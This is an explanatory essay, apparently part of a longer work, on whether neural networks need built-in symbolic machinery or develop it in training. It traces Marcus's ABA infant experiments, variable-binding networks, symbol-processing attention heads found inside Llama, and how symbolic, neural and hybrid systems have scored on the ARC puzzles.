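Recognising something familiar can also mislead a model. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that both models mistook new games for ones they knew, such as Tetris, Frogger and Breakout. The analogies rested on how the games looked, and the models wasted moves trying rules that didn't apply.

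## Must symbols be built into a network, or do they form in training?

A language model that solves letter-string puzzles might apply a rule with variables, or it might combine many weaker regularities that usually lead to the same answer. Marcus argued in the late 1990s that the neural networks of the day could not learn such rules, and that a mind needs dedicated mechanisms for handling variables. Researchers have since built such mechanisms into networks and, more recently, looked inside ordinary language models to see whether similar ones form in training.

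### The ABA test

In 1999, Marcus and three colleagues played two minutes of made-up three-word sentences to seven-month-old infants. Some infants heard sentences with the pattern ABA, such as "ga ti ga" and "li na li". Others heard ABB, such as "ga ti ti" and "li na na". The researchers then played sentences made entirely of new words, such as "wo fe wo" and "wo fe fe", from a speaker behind a flashing light, and timed how long each infant looked at the light. Infants looked for about nine seconds when a sentence broke the pattern they had heard and about six when it followed the pattern. Fifteen of the 16 infants showed this difference. In a later experiment, all 16 infants distinguished ABB from AAB, so they weren't just noticing whether a sentence contained an immediate repetition.

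The test words were new, so the infants couldn't have relied on knowing which word tends to follow which. Marcus concluded that they had learned a rule with variables, such as "the third item is the same as the first".

A simple recurrent network failed the same test because it has a separate input unit for each word. Training on "ga" adjusts the links from the "ga" unit but leaves the links from the "wo" unit at their arbitrary starting values, so what the network learns about "ga" doesn't apply to "wo". Marcus argued that such a network can follow a rule only for items it was trained on, whereas a rule with variables covers any item.

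This argument is strongest for networks that treat each word as unrelated to the others, because a network that starts from sounds or pixels has some way of relating a new item to familiar ones. The infants had also been listening to speech for seven months and might have learned to notice repetition in that time, while the network had no earlier experience. The experiment is good evidence that infants use something like variables, but weaker evidence that they are born able to do so.

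### Networks with machinery for variables

Webb, Sinha and Cohen (2020), in *Emergent Symbols through Binding in External Memory*, describe a network with variable binding built in, the Emergent Symbol Binding Network (ESBN). It has a memory with two columns. One column stores each picture the network receives, as a vector. The other stores a label for that picture, also a vector, which a part of the network called the controller writes. The controller never receives the pictures themselves. For three pictures in the pattern ABA, the process goes roughly like this:

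1. The first picture goes into the memory, and the controller writes a label beside it.
2. The second picture arrives. It is a poor match for the first, so the controller receives a low match score and writes a different label.
3. The third picture matches the first. The controller receives the first picture's label again, with a high match score.

The controller receives much the same information for any three pictures in this pattern, so a rule it learns from one set of pictures should work for others. Webb and colleagues tested this with pictures of 100 written characters. They trained networks on puzzles made from a few of the characters and tested them on puzzles made from the rest:

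| Task | Characters in training | Guessing | ESBN | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Say whether two pictures are the same | 2 | 50% | 100.0% | 72.3% |
| Find the pair with the same relation as a given pair | 5 | 50% | 95.0% | 79.8% |
| Complete a row that has the same three pictures as the row above | 5 | 25% | 99.7% | 32.1% |
| Complete a row in the pattern ABA, ABB or AAA | 5 | 25% | 99.2% | 67.1% |

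When training covered all 100 characters, the transformer scored 98.3 per cent on the last task, so its main difficulty was applying the rule to new pictures. The ESBN also learned faster: it needed 100 to 200 weight updates, while the other networks needed thousands or tens of thousands on most tasks.

The memory doesn't account for all of this. Every network in the table also rescaled each picture's vector relative to the others in the same puzzle. Without this step, the ESBN scored 50 per cent on the same-or-different task, no better than guessing, but still scored 95.2 per cent on the ABA task. The researchers also presented the pictures one at a time, so the network didn't have to pick objects out of a scene.

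A second design changes the transformer itself. An ordinary transformer moves information between positions using attention heads, of which each layer has several. For every pair of positions i and j, a head calculates a weight Rᵢⱼ that depends on how the items there compare. It then adds up information from all the positions in proportion to those weights. Altabaa, Webb and colleagues (2023), in *Abstractors and relational cross-attention*, changed what the head adds up:

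Ordinary attention: output at i = Σⱼ Rᵢⱼ v(xⱼ)

Relational attention: output at i = Σⱼ Rᵢⱼ sⱼ

Here v(xⱼ) is a vector that depends on the item at position j. The vector sⱼ, which they call a symbol, identifies the position regardless of the item there. Suppose a head at the third word gives a weight of 1 to an identical earlier word and 0 to a different one. For "ga ti ga", ordinary attention produces v(ga), and for "wo fe wo" it produces v(wo). Relational attention produces s₁ both times, which indicates that the third word is the same as the first.

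*The Relational Bottleneck as an Inductive Bias for Efficient Abstraction* (2023) discusses designs like this, which pass the relations between items, but not the items' own features, to the later stages of a network. The relation networks trained on Raven's-style puzzles also compare items in pairs, but they pass on the features too.

Altabaa and colleagues tested their network, the Abstractor, on sorting lists of ten random objects. It needed far fewer examples than a transformer of similar size. The advantage disappeared when they put ordinary attention back into an otherwise identical network. Training first on a different ordering of the same objects also helped the Abstractor learn the new ordering, but didn't help the transformer.

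The Abstractor also improved results on school-style algebra, such as expanding (2x + 3)(x − 1). The particular numbers matter in these problems, so the researchers ran the Abstractor alongside ordinary transformer layers instead of replacing them. They accept that a standard transformer can also learn relations with enough data.

### Inside Llama

Large language models have a great deal of data. Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave Marcus's patterns to Llama3-70B, an openly available model from Meta with 70 billion parameters. Each prompt had two complete examples and an unfinished third, all made from randomly chosen tokens:

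```
iac    ilege   iac
ptest  yi      ptest
ks     ixe     ?
```

The answer is "ks". Llama got 95 per cent of such prompts right. The tokens have no meaningful connection with each other, so the model couldn't have relied on which ones usually occur together. Yang and colleagues propose that it finds the answer in three stages, each carried out by a different set of attention heads:

1. **Symbol abstraction heads**, in the early layers, work at the third token of each complete example. At the second "iac", they find the matching token in first position. They pass on mainly its position and little about the token itself, which marks the second "iac" as an instance of A. In an ABB example, the match would be in second position and the result would be B.
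2. **Symbolic induction heads**, in the middle layers, work at the end of the prompt. They look back to the third token of each example, find A both times, and predict that A comes next.
3. **Retrieval heads**, in the late layers, look for the token that A stands for in the unfinished example. They find "ks" and copy it to the output.

This resembles how an ordinary computer uses a variable as an address to find a value. It requires the model to have already linked A to "ks". Yang and colleagues assume it does this by adding a vector for the variable to the vector at that token's position, as earlier research on language models suggests.

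To test the proposal, the researchers used causal mediation analysis, which copies part of a model's internal activity from one prompt into another and measures how the output changes. Their pairs of prompts looked like this:

```
Prompt 1 (ABA)                Prompt 2 (ABB)
iac    ilege   iac            ilege   iac     iac
ptest  yi      ptest          yi      ptest   ptest
ks     ixe     ?              ixe     ks      ?
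```

Each complete example ends in the same token in both prompts, but that token plays the part of A in the first prompt and B in the second. Suppose we copy a head's output at "ptest" from prompt 2 into prompt 1. If the head carries only the token's identity, nothing should change. If it carries the role, the model should move towards treating prompt 1 as ABB and answering "ixe". The right answer to both prompts is "ks", so a shift towards "ixe" can't come from copying over prompt 2's answer.

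The size of the effect is

s = (f(c₁\*)[y\*] − f(c₁\*)[y]) − (f(c₁)[y\*] − f(c₁)[y])

where f(c)[y] is the score the model gives to y as the next token after prompt c. The original prompt is c₁, and c₁\* is the same prompt with the copied activity. The original answer, "ks", is y, and the answer the hypothesis predicts, "ixe", is y\*. Suppose the model first gives "ks" a score of 12 and "ixe" a score of 9, and after the change gives them 10 and 11. Then s = (11 − 10) − (9 − 12) = 4. A positive number means that the output moved in the predicted direction, even if "ks" is still ahead.

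Yang and colleagues used the same pairs to find the symbolic induction heads, but copied activity at the end of the prompt. To find the retrieval heads, they used two prompts with the same rule and reversed the last two tokens, so that the copied activity should carry "ixe" itself. Only a small share of Llama's 5,120 heads (80 layers of 64) had clear effects, and these appeared in the expected order from early to late layers.

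The researchers then switched heads off, starting with the highest-scoring ones. The probability of the right answer soon fell to zero. When they instead switched off the lowest-scoring heads in the same layers, they had to remove almost all the heads in the model to get the same result. Llama therefore needs the high-scoring heads to do this task.

The symbolic induction heads may do more than process symbols. They are largely the same heads that other researchers had found carrying a summary of whatever task a prompt demonstrates (the two sets of scores have a correlation of 0.82), so switching them off might damage many kinds of learning from examples. They are mostly different from standard induction heads, which complete literal repetitions. Sawant and Krejčí (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, give the example of a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later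 repeats "Aunt". An induction head finds the earlier "Aunt" and helps to predict "Sally". That wouldn't help with "ks", which appears only once in the prompt.

The variables in Llama are also imperfect, because they keep some information about the particular token. The symbol abstraction heads produced similar outputs whenever tokens played the same role, but the outputs were even more similar when the tokens were also the same. Yang and colleagues suggest that this could explain why language models, like people, sometimes reason better about some subjects than others even when the logic is identical.

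In a revised version of the paper, Yang and colleagues examined 13 models from four families and found good evidence for the three stages in three of the families. The exception was GPT-2, the oldest, which also did poorly on the task. Yang and colleagues found similar stages when models solved letter-string and verbal analogies, but note that different tasks may use different heads.

In *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*, Wessel traced the stages in three model families and found them active even when a prompt had too few examples for the model to do well. With one example, accuracy was 17 per cent, but copying in activity from prompts with more examples raised it to 88 per cent. The mechanism seems to be there already, and further examples strengthen its effect.

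### Training networks from scratch

Llama's designers didn't build in these heads, but they did use a transformer, which already compares positions and can retrieve information stored at one position for use at another. In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) investigated whether the heads form because of this design or because of the training data. They trained networks from scratch on a smaller version of the task, with one complete example followed by an unfinished one. In "p q p r s", for instance, the answer is r. Most of the networks were transformers with 12 layers and about 90 million parameters.

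To compare many networks, they needed a single measure of whether a network represents the rule separately from the tokens. They averaged the network's activity at the third token over 1,000 ABA prompts, and again over 1,000 ABB prompts made from the same tokens. Averaging should cancel out whatever is specific to particular tokens, so the difference between the two averages should represent the rule alone. On a new ABA prompt, they then changed the activity at the third token in every layer:

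new activity = old activity − ABA average + ABB average

They did the reverse on ABB prompts. They did not change the prompt itself. The flip rate is the percentage of prompts on which the network now gives the other rule's answer. For "p q p r s", a flip means answering s instead of r. The flip rate can be high only if the network represents the rule in much the same way whatever the tokens are, and uses that representation when it answers.

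The flip rate depended heavily on how varied the training data were:

| What varied | Least varied data | Flip rate | Most varied data | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of training examples | 200 | near 0% | 100,000 or more | 100% |
| Tokens that always play the same role | All | near 0% | None | 98% |
| Size of the vocabulary | 50 tokens | 0% | 500 tokens or more | close to 100% |
| Number of rules, with 100 tokens | 2 | 5% | 10 | 95% |

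The effect of the number of training examples is the least surprising result. A set of 200 examples contained at most 800 of the 10,000 tokens in the vocabulary, and a network trained on it failed completely on new prompts, so it had no general solution to examine.

The experiment on roles is more informative, because the networks answered new prompts of the familiar kind almost perfectly whatever their flip rate. Li and Webb made some tokens appear only as A and others only as B. If every token has a fixed role, a network doesn't need to compare the tokens in the example. When the third token is always a B, the rule must be ABB, so the answer is the last token in the prompt. This shortcut fails if the tokens exchange roles.

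Li and Webb therefore reversed the roles in a further test. With a vocabulary of 100 tokens, networks that had trained entirely on tokens with fixed roles failed. With a much larger vocabulary, networks trained the same way passed, possibly because learning the roles of thousands of tokens is harder than learning to compare two tokens. The flip rates for this experiment also come from prompts with reversed roles, so a low rate may partly reflect trouble with unfamiliar prompts.

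The effect of adding rules is harder to interpret. The two rules were the usual ABA and ABB, while the ten rules were five-token patterns such as ABABA and ABCBA, so either the number of rules or their length could have raised the flip rate from 5 to 95 per cent.

Li and Webb took these measurements when each network first became accurate. With vocabularies of 50 or 100 tokens, the flip rate rose sharply if training continued long after that point. The network that Wu and colleagues trained on chains of assignments also learned a shortcut first and the general method much later.

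A much smaller transformer, with two layers and about half a million parameters, had a flip rate of 96 per cent as soon as it became accurate on a vocabulary of 50 tokens, compared with zero for the full-sized network at that stage. The smaller network took longer to become accurate, perhaps because it lacked the capacity for the shortcut.

The design of the network made little difference. Li and Webb altered the transformer in three ways, each removing a feature that seemed useful for handling variables. Two of the altered networks still had flip rates of 100 per cent, and the third, which compared tokens by a different calculation, averaged about 90 per cent. They then tried a multilayer perceptron, which has no attention. It receives the vectors for all the tokens as one long list and passes them through ordinary layers of units. Its flip rate was 100 per cent in all five runs, though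 it took about 40,000 training steps to reach its best accuracy, compared with 20,000 for the transformer.

A second task gave similar results. The network reads a sequence such as "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob", with arbitrary tokens in place of the names and adjectives, and has to answer "tall". The researchers swapped the activity that marks whether the question is about the first pair or the second. The flip rate was 100 per cent when tokens could play either role and 44 per cent when none could. The plain perceptron again reached 100 per cent.

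### How far this answers Marcus

Li and Webb conclude that symbolic mechanisms arise mainly from varied data rather than from the network's design. The evidence is strong that their tasks don't require built-in machinery. But all their comparisons between designs used five million training prompts, so they provide little evidence about what happens when data are scarce. The ESBN learned the ABA task from puzzles made with only five characters, and the Abstractor learned to sort from far fewer examples than a transformer. Built-in machinery may therefore help most when training data are limited, as convolution does in vision.

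The successful networks had also trained on nearly all the tokens in their tests. With 100,000 examples and a vocabulary of 10,000, each token appears about 40 times on average. But Marcus's infants heard words that were new to them, and he originally objected that networks need to train on every item a rule covers. Varied training data meet that requirement but don't remove it. The reversed-role tests partly answer Marcus, since networks with large vocabularies could apply the rule to tokens in roles those tokens had never had in training. The ESBN's results on unfamiliar characters are closer to what the infants did, though.

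These tasks are also much simpler than language modelling. The prompts have five tokens and usually follow one of two rules. The trained transformers developed symbol abstraction heads like Llama's, but they applied the rule differently. They represented the two tokens of the unfinished example in separate parts of the activity at the end of the prompt, one for each role, and the middle layers then moved the correct token into the part that determines the output. Li and Webb found no symbolic induction heads or retrieval heads. They suspect that these need a greater variety of rules, or more uncertainty about which rule applies, but they haven't tested this. So the experiments help explain how Llama might learn to recognise the pattern much more than how it learns to complete it.

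With only two rules, a network needs to record only whether the example's third token matches the first or the second. A flip rate of 100 per cent shows that it records this in a consistent form and acts on it. This record is an abstraction because it leaves out which tokens were involved, but an internal switch with two settings would be enough to hold it. The flip rate can't distinguish such a switch from a system that can bind any number of variables. Li and Webb acknowledge that they don't know how the perceptron carries out the task.

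Yang and colleagues call a mechanism symbolic if its variables stay the same whatever values they take and the model uses them to find values stored elsewhere. The standard in logic and programming is stricter. There, a rule can be applied to its own results, with no limit except memory. For example, the rule for "grandparent" applies the parent relation twice, and applying the whole rule to a grandparent gives great-great-grandparents. A symbolic program also gives the same result every time, whereas Llama gets one in twenty ABA or ABB prompts wrong.

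Transformers can do much more in principle. *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks* (Smolensky et al., 2025) presents a symbolic programming language that can express any computation and shows how to translate its programs into a type of transformer. But the transformer's weights are set by design, so this doesn't show that training would find them.

McCoy and colleagues use "symbolic" in another sense, for vectors that combine each item with its role, as in the earlier example of CA and AC. They replaced the vectors inside trained networks with ones calculated from a formula that combines items and roles in this way, and the networks behaved almost as before. After a language model had read "the clever doctor helped the lawyer", they also changed the role of "clever" in its vectors, and the model then behaved as though the lawyer were the clever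 one.

The formula also worked for combinations of words and roles that were left out when fitting it. For example, after being fitted to sentences in which "scientist" was never the subject, it worked for sentences in which "scientist" was the subject. This is good evidence that the networks combine words and roles systematically, which Fodor and Pylyshyn doubted networks would do without special design. However, this evidence is about how networks represent sentences, and a network can represent a sentence correctly and still make mistakes when reasoning from it.

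Yang and colleagues think their results partly support both sides. Llama's heads formed in training, which counts against the claim that symbol processing has to be innate. But the model stopped solving the puzzles without those heads, so the results also fit Fodor and Pylyshyn's view that abstract thought needs some form of symbol processing.

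## How have the two routes fared on the ARC puzzles?

Researchers have tried hand-built programs, trained networks and mixtures of the two on the ARC puzzles, which makes ARC the closest thing to a common test of the two routes. In 2020 the best program solved about a fifth of the hidden puzzles in ARC-AGI-1. In December 2026 the winning contest entry solved 91.25 per cent of the hidden puzzles in ARC-AGI-2, which are harder. The scores are hard to interpret without knowing how much knowledge people gave each system in advance, because that amount varies widely.

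### What the puzzles are meant to measure

In his 2019 paper *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet argued that skill at a task is poor evidence of intelligence, because developers can produce skill with enough built-in knowledge or training data. A chess program, for example, can play superbly and do nothing else. He proposed measuring how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given its starting knowledge and amount of practice. In *ARC Prize 2025*, he and his colleagues describe the target as solving new problems that the system was neither designed nor trained to solve. Every ARC puzzle therefore has its own rule, and the puzzles assume only knowledge that children typically have before age four.

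The official tests also use hidden puzzles. ARC-AGI-2 has 120 "semi-private" puzzles, which could leak because testers send them to companies' models over the internet. Another 120 are fully private, and testers use them only on contest entries that run offline.

A typical person scores below the 100 per cent often cited as the human score. Two people tried the private puzzles of ARC-AGI-1 and scored 97 and 98 per cent, solving all of them between them. Solim LeGris and colleagues at New York University tested online workers in 2024, who averaged 76 per cent on the public training puzzles and 64 per cent on the harder public evaluation puzzles. For ARC-AGI-2, the organisers gave each puzzle to between two and ten members of the public and kept only puzzles that at least two of them solved, so the 100 per cent follows from how they chose the puzzles. According to Vahdati and colleagues, the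 average tester scored 60 per cent.

### A search through hand-written functions

Johan Sokrates Wind, who competed as "icecuber", won the first ARC contest in 2020 with a purely symbolic program. He wrote 142 grid operations, counting different settings of the same operation separately. They included cropping a grid to one object, reflecting it and filling enclosed areas. The program searched for short chains of these operations that turned every example input in a puzzle into its output. There are about 400 million chains of four operations alone, so the program saved work by merging chains that produced identical grids.

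Wind's program, which used brute-force search, solved about 20 per cent of the hidden puzzles. Together, the contest's entries solved 49 per cent, and most of them also relied on brute-force search, so a good part of ARC-AGI-1 could be solved this way. Wind's program needed no training, but he chose its operations after studying the public puzzles, so they reflected his knowledge of what ARC rules tend to involve.

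This kind of search fails on longer rules. Going from four operations to eight raises the number of possible chains from 400 million to about 165 quadrillion. The same program later scored 17 per cent on semi-private puzzles from ARC-AGI-1 and 1.6 per cent on those from ARC-AGI-2.

### Training on the puzzle itself

A puzzle's few examples can be enough to adjust a network that already knows a good deal about grids. In the 2024 contest, a team called the ARChitects used this idea, test-time training, to score 53.5 per cent on the private puzzles of ARC-AGI-1. (Another team, MindsAI, scored 55.5 with a similar method but did not publish its solution, so the ARChitects won.)

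The main difficulty is finding enough practice material. Ekin Akyürek and colleagues made theirs by hiding each example's answer in turn and asking the network to work it out from the others. They then rotated and reflected the grids and renamed the colours to make more problems. The red-and-blue puzzle described earlier would give practice problems like these:

```
Original colours
  Given       . R . B    becomes    B . . R
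  Given       . B B .    becomes    B B . .
  Practise    R . . .    becomes    ?          (answer: . . . R)

Colours swapped
  Given       . B . R    becomes    R . . B
  Given       . R R .    becomes    R R . .
  Practise    B . . .    becomes    ?          (answer: . . . B)
```

Three examples and eight ways of rotating or reflecting a grid give 24 problems, and renaming the colours gives thousands more. The network trains briefly on these, answers the real test, and then returns to its earlier weights for the next puzzle. Akyürek's team found that this training made a network up to six times as accurate.

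The ARChitects also improved the way their network chose an answer. A language model writes a grid one token at a time and gives each possible token a probability, so the probability of a whole grid is the product of these. The team's program explored every partial grid, dropping any whose probability fell below a cut-off. The ARChitects set this at 17 per cent in 2024, which allows at most five complete grids. A faster search let them lower it to 7 per cent in 2025, which allows up to 14. The program then ranked the candidates by the probability the network gave each one when the puzzle was rotated, reflected or recoloured (Nguyen and Trinh, 2026, *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics*). A wrong answer may get a high probability in one version of the puzzle, but it is less likely to get one in every version.

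Test-time training stores the puzzle's rule in the network's weights, where nobody can read it. People still supply some of the knowledge, such as the fact that rotating an ARC puzzle or changing its colours produces another valid puzzle.

### Writing a program or writing the answer

A network can also write its rule as a program. In 2024, Wen-Ding Li and colleagues compared this approach, which they call induction, with transduction, in which a network writes the answer grid directly. They used two networks with the same design and trained them on the same puzzles. The induction network wrote Python programs meant to turn each input into its output. As Nguyen and Trinh describe, a language model had produced the training puzzles by writing variations on a small set of puzzle-generating programs.

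The network that wrote programs and the network that answered directly each solved, at best, roughly 40 per cent of the public evaluation puzzles in ARC-AGI-1. Together they solved 56.75 per cent, so they were often solving different puzzles. This was not just luck, because when the researchers retrained the networks from different starting weights, networks of the same kind tended to solve the same puzzles, while networks of different kinds did not. Writing programs worked better when a rule needed exact calculation or combined several concepts, and answering directly worked better when the rule depended on something perceptual that is hard to put into code.

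Programs also have the advantage that a computer can run them on the examples, and the combined system used this to check them. If it found a program that reproduced every example, it used that program. Otherwise, it used the direct answer. A program can pass this check and still be wrong on the test. The gain that Case and Danger got from adding their symbolic AlexNot to a neural system fits the same pattern.

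Programs did poorly on ARC-AGI-2 at first. In *Solving ARC Prize Tasks by Writing Python Code*, Trelis reports scoring 1.67 per cent after about three months of work. Berman, in *How I got the highest score on ARC-AGI again*, found that many of the new rules were too complex to express neatly in Python, and switched to having a language model write and revise them in English. Stronger models have since removed much of this difficulty; Frieder's program-writing system scored 87.22 per cent.

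### Very small networks

The ARChitects started from a language model already trained on a large amount of text, whereas Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau's Tiny Recursive Model (TRM) was trained from scratch. TRM has 7 million weights, one ten-thousandth as many as Llama3-70B. It scored 45 per cent on ARC-AGI-1 and 8 per cent on ARC-AGI-2.

TRM stores the puzzle's input, its current answer and some working notes as vectors. The network updates the notes several times, then uses them to revise the answer, and repeats this for up to 16 rounds. Every round uses the same small set of weights, so TRM can carry out a long calculation without being a large network. Later rounds can also correct mistakes from earlier ones.

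*ARC Prize 2025* classes TRM among methods with no pretraining, which is true only in the sense that it doesn't start from a language model. It still trains on many ARC puzzles besides the one it has to solve. *Pretraining and Test-Time Training Budgets Matter for ARC* (2026) reports that TRM does much worse when it can train only on the test puzzles' examples. Training a small network can also take a lot of computing. *Test-time Adaptation of Tiny Recursive Models* (McGovern, 2025) notes that TRM originally needed far more computing than the ARC contest allowed. McGovern's version trained on 1,280 public puzzles for 48 hours on four data-centre processors before it reached 10 per cent on the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles.

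Other small networks have since matched or beaten TRM on the first version:

- *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (2026) presents a simplified TRM that scores 50.0 per cent on ARC-AGI-1 but only 8.3 on ARC-AGI-2.
- Hu, Cy and colleagues (2026), in *ARC Is a Vision Problem*, treat each grid as a picture and use a standard vision network. With test-time training, it scores 60.4 per cent on ARC-AGI-1, close to the human average.
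- Vakde, in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, trained a small transformer in an hour and a half on a single graphics card. It scores 7 per cent on ARC-AGI-2.

Vakde's network uses one shared set of weights for what the puzzles have in common and a separate vector for what is particular to each. Training adjusts each vector until the network reproduces that puzzle's examples, and the vector then represents the puzzle's rule.

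CompressARC, by Isaac Liao and Albert Gu, trains a new network for each puzzle, using only that puzzle. The network's 76,000 weights start at random values, and training takes about 20 minutes on an ordinary graphics card. Like DreamCoder and AlexNot, CompressARC looks for the shortest description of the examples, but it represents the solution as numbers that training can adjust gradually, so it doesn't have to search through separate programs.

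CompressARC solves 20 per cent of the evaluation puzzles in ARC-AGI-1 and 4 per cent of the puzzles in ARC-AGI-2. The first score is close to that of Wind's hand-written search, which was tested on different puzzles. Liao and Gu built their knowledge of ARC into the network's structure, which treats all colours alike and all orientations of a grid alike. Within those limits, CompressARC is unusually clear evidence that a network can find a new rule from a few examples, because it had no earlier training on practice puzzles to draw on.

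### From 24 to 91 per cent

A team at NVIDIA won the 2025 contest with NVARC, which scored 24.03 per cent on the private puzzles of ARC-AGI-2 at a cost of about 20 cents per puzzle. NVARC followed the ARChitects' 2024 method, using a language model of about 4 billion weights. The team's main addition was a large set of artificial puzzles for training. Nguyen and Trinh report that the team trained the network on 3.26 million samples, including rotated and recoloured copies.

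The contest rules limited every entry to four modest graphics processors and 12 hours for 240 puzzles, or three minutes each. Companies' own models faced no such limit in 2025 and did much better, but at a higher price. ARC Prize (2025) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 37.6 per cent at $2.20 per puzzle. Some of that money went on unnecessary reasoning. Google's Gemini 3 Pro solved one ARC-AGI-1 puzzle with 96 tokens of reasoning, while Gemini 3 Deep Think, a version that reasons for longer, used 138,000 on the same puzzle.

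In January 2026, *ARC Prize 2025* said that reaching the contest's target of 85 per cent was now mainly a matter of engineering, and this proved correct within the year. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Yi-Chia Chen won with 91.25 per cent on the private puzzles and that three other teams passed 85. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, running without the contest's limits, scored 95.8 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, according to ARC Prize results that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in November 2026.

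Nguyen and Trinh's experiments help explain such rapid progress. They raised the average score of NVARC's network on the semi-private puzzles to 33.06 per cent through further training and better scheduling. They then tried Qwen3.8-27B, an open model that writes out its reasoning, and raised its score from 26.81 to 44.03 per cent. Most of the gain came from using the 12 hours better, for example by limiting how long the model could reason and having it write a program that could be checked against the examples. A larger model in the same family reached 56.67 per cent. Better general-purpose models and fitting them into three minutes per puzzle therefore both helped.

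Chen's score alone isn't evidence for either route, since an entry can combine a network with programs. The clearest example of a network working without a pretrained language model is another 2026 entry that Faisal mentions. It scored 35.69 per cent on the contest's public leaderboard with 76 million weights, about a fiftieth as many as NVARC. It was trained from scratch, so it had no help from web text, though it may have learned from artificial puzzles.

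### Does the drop from version 1 to version 2 show a shared limit?

Vahdati and colleagues surveyed 82 approaches in March 2026. They concluded that symbolic, neural and hybrid systems all score two to three times lower on ARC-AGI-2 than on ARC-AGI-1, and that this reveals a fundamental limit on combining concepts. The scores of individual systems, including several in their own survey, vary much more than that:

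| System | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | Score falls by a factor of | Odds fall by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wind's 2020 search | 17% | 1.6% | 10.6 | 12.6 |
| TRM | 45% | 8% | 5.6 | 9.4 |
| CompressARC | 20% | 4% | 5.0 | 6.0 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 90.5% | 54.2% | 1.7 | 8.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.0% | 68.8% | 1.4 | 6.0 |
| Gemini 3 Deep Think | 96% | 84.6% | 1.1 | 4.4 |

None of these systems' scores fell by a factor of two to three. The winning contest score did, from 53.5 per cent in 2024 to 24.03 per cent in 2025, but different systems achieved those two scores.

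The last column uses odds (successes per failure) because the ratio of two scores is a poor measure of difficulty. A system that scores 96 per cent on the first version will show a small ratio if it does at all well on the second. The drops in odds are more alike, which suggests that ARC-AGI-2 was considerably harder for every approach, as its designers intended.

Online workers scored 64 per cent on the first version and testers scored 60 per cent on the second, which suggests that people find the second only slightly harder. The comparison may be misleading, because different people took the two tests and the organisers dropped ARC-AGI-2 puzzles that too few people solved. But it supports the part of the survey's claim that, in early 2026, adding more steps to a puzzle lowered machines' scores more than people's.

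It doesn't support calling this a fundamental limit. Gemini 3 Deep Think's score of 84.6 per cent was already evidence against that in March. Vahdati and colleagues responded to such results by arguing that companies had narrowed the gap only by spending far more per puzzle, while cheap contest entries still scored 16 to 24 per cent. Chen's result largely removes this objection, because it was achieved under the same contest limits on hardware and time that NVARC had faced a year earlier. However, those limits apply only to running a system. They exclude the computing used to train a large language model beforehand, which Chollet's definition of intelligence would include.

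Small networks without that background still score much lower on ARC-AGI-2 than on ARC-AGI-1. The best of those that scored 44 to 60 per cent on ARC-AGI-1 have mostly stayed near 8 per cent on ARC-AGI-2. The main exception is the 76-million-weight entry.

### How new are the puzzles to the systems that solve them?

Keeping the test puzzles hidden prevents a system from memorising their answers, but the system can still practise on thousands of similar puzzles. NVARC used 3.26 million samples, and *ARC-AGI-2 Technical Report* describes a separate entry whose makers generated more than 2.3 million artificial puzzles to train a network with about 200 million weights. If the practice puzzles cover most of the concepts in the hidden ones, the test is closer to the training distribution, and a high score is weaker evidence of intelligence as Chollet defines it.

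General-purpose language models must also have had ARC material in their training data. Testers give them grids of digits without saying which digit stands for which colour, yet *ARC Prize 2025 refinement loops drive AI reasoning progress* (2025) reports that the models use ARC's own colour scheme in their reasoning. They could hardly have guessed the whole scheme. The paper concludes that AI reasoning still depends on how well a model's training covers the subject, in a way that human reasoning does not.

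A model can have learned the colour scheme without having memorised the answers, though. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (Land, 2026) describes a system built on commercial language models that scored 76.11 per cent on the public puzzles and 72.9 per cent on the semi-private ones. The public puzzles and their answers had been online for almost a year, so if the models had mostly been recalling answers, the gap between the two scores should have been much larger.

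Nguyen and Trinh tested whether more artificial puzzles would help NVARC's network. They wrote a program that produced 12,000 distinct rules and 95,993 puzzles, and checked that simple shortcuts, such as copying an example's answer, could not solve them. Training on these puzzles brought no improvement, but training on 1,920 real ARC puzzles raised the average score from 28.96 to 31.72 per cent.

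The artificial puzzles had grids about twice as large as the real ones, and their outputs had the same shape as their inputs in only 10 per cent of cases, compared with 70 per cent in ARC-AGI-2's public evaluation set. NVARC's network had also already trained on millions of artificial samples, so it may have had little left to gain from more training of this kind. The result is evidence against the idea that simply generating more puzzles will raise a score. It also suggests that resemblance to ARC matters, as critics of practice puzzles would expect.

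Chollet published the training puzzles so that solvers could learn the basic concepts, and Vakde observes that every concept in the evaluation puzzles also appears in the training ones. Even a perfect score on ARC-AGI-2 would therefore mainly show that a system can combine familiar concepts into new rules. That is a real achievement, which Fodor and Pylyshyn thought networks could not explain, but a much smaller one than forming concepts in an unfamiliar domain. Wind could also learn the concepts from the training puzzles before he wrote his operations.

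A right answer may also come from a partial grasp of the rule. *PotARCin* (2026) adds five tests to each puzzle, including defining the rule, generating new examples of it and applying it in reverse. On the public training puzzles of ARC-AGI-1, Claude Opus 4.6 produced the right grid 87.6 per cent of the time but passed all five extra tests only 37.6 per cent of the time. Much of that gap comes from requiring the model to pass all five tests on the same puzzle. It passed each test between 67 and 91 per cent of the time, and if those results were independent, it would pass all five only 30 per cent of the time. It did worst at defining the rule, at 66.8 per cent, so on at least a fifth of the puzzles it got the grid right without passing that test.

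## What changes when a network writes and tests its own programs?

When a network's program fails on a puzzle's examples, the errors can show the network what to correct. Systems that use this feedback repeat four steps:

1. The network reads the examples and writes a program, usually in Python.
2. An interpreter, the software that carries out a program's instructions, runs it on each example input.
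3. A few lines of ordinary code compare the results with the example outputs.
4. If any cell is wrong, the network receives the differences and writes a new version.

Here the network writes the whole program in a language that people designed for general use, whereas DreamCoder's network could only guide a search through a library of functions.

Take a small puzzle, with R for red and G for grey:

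```
Example 1    R . . .      becomes    . . . R
Example 2    R . G .      becomes    . R G .
Test         . G R . .    becomes    ?
```

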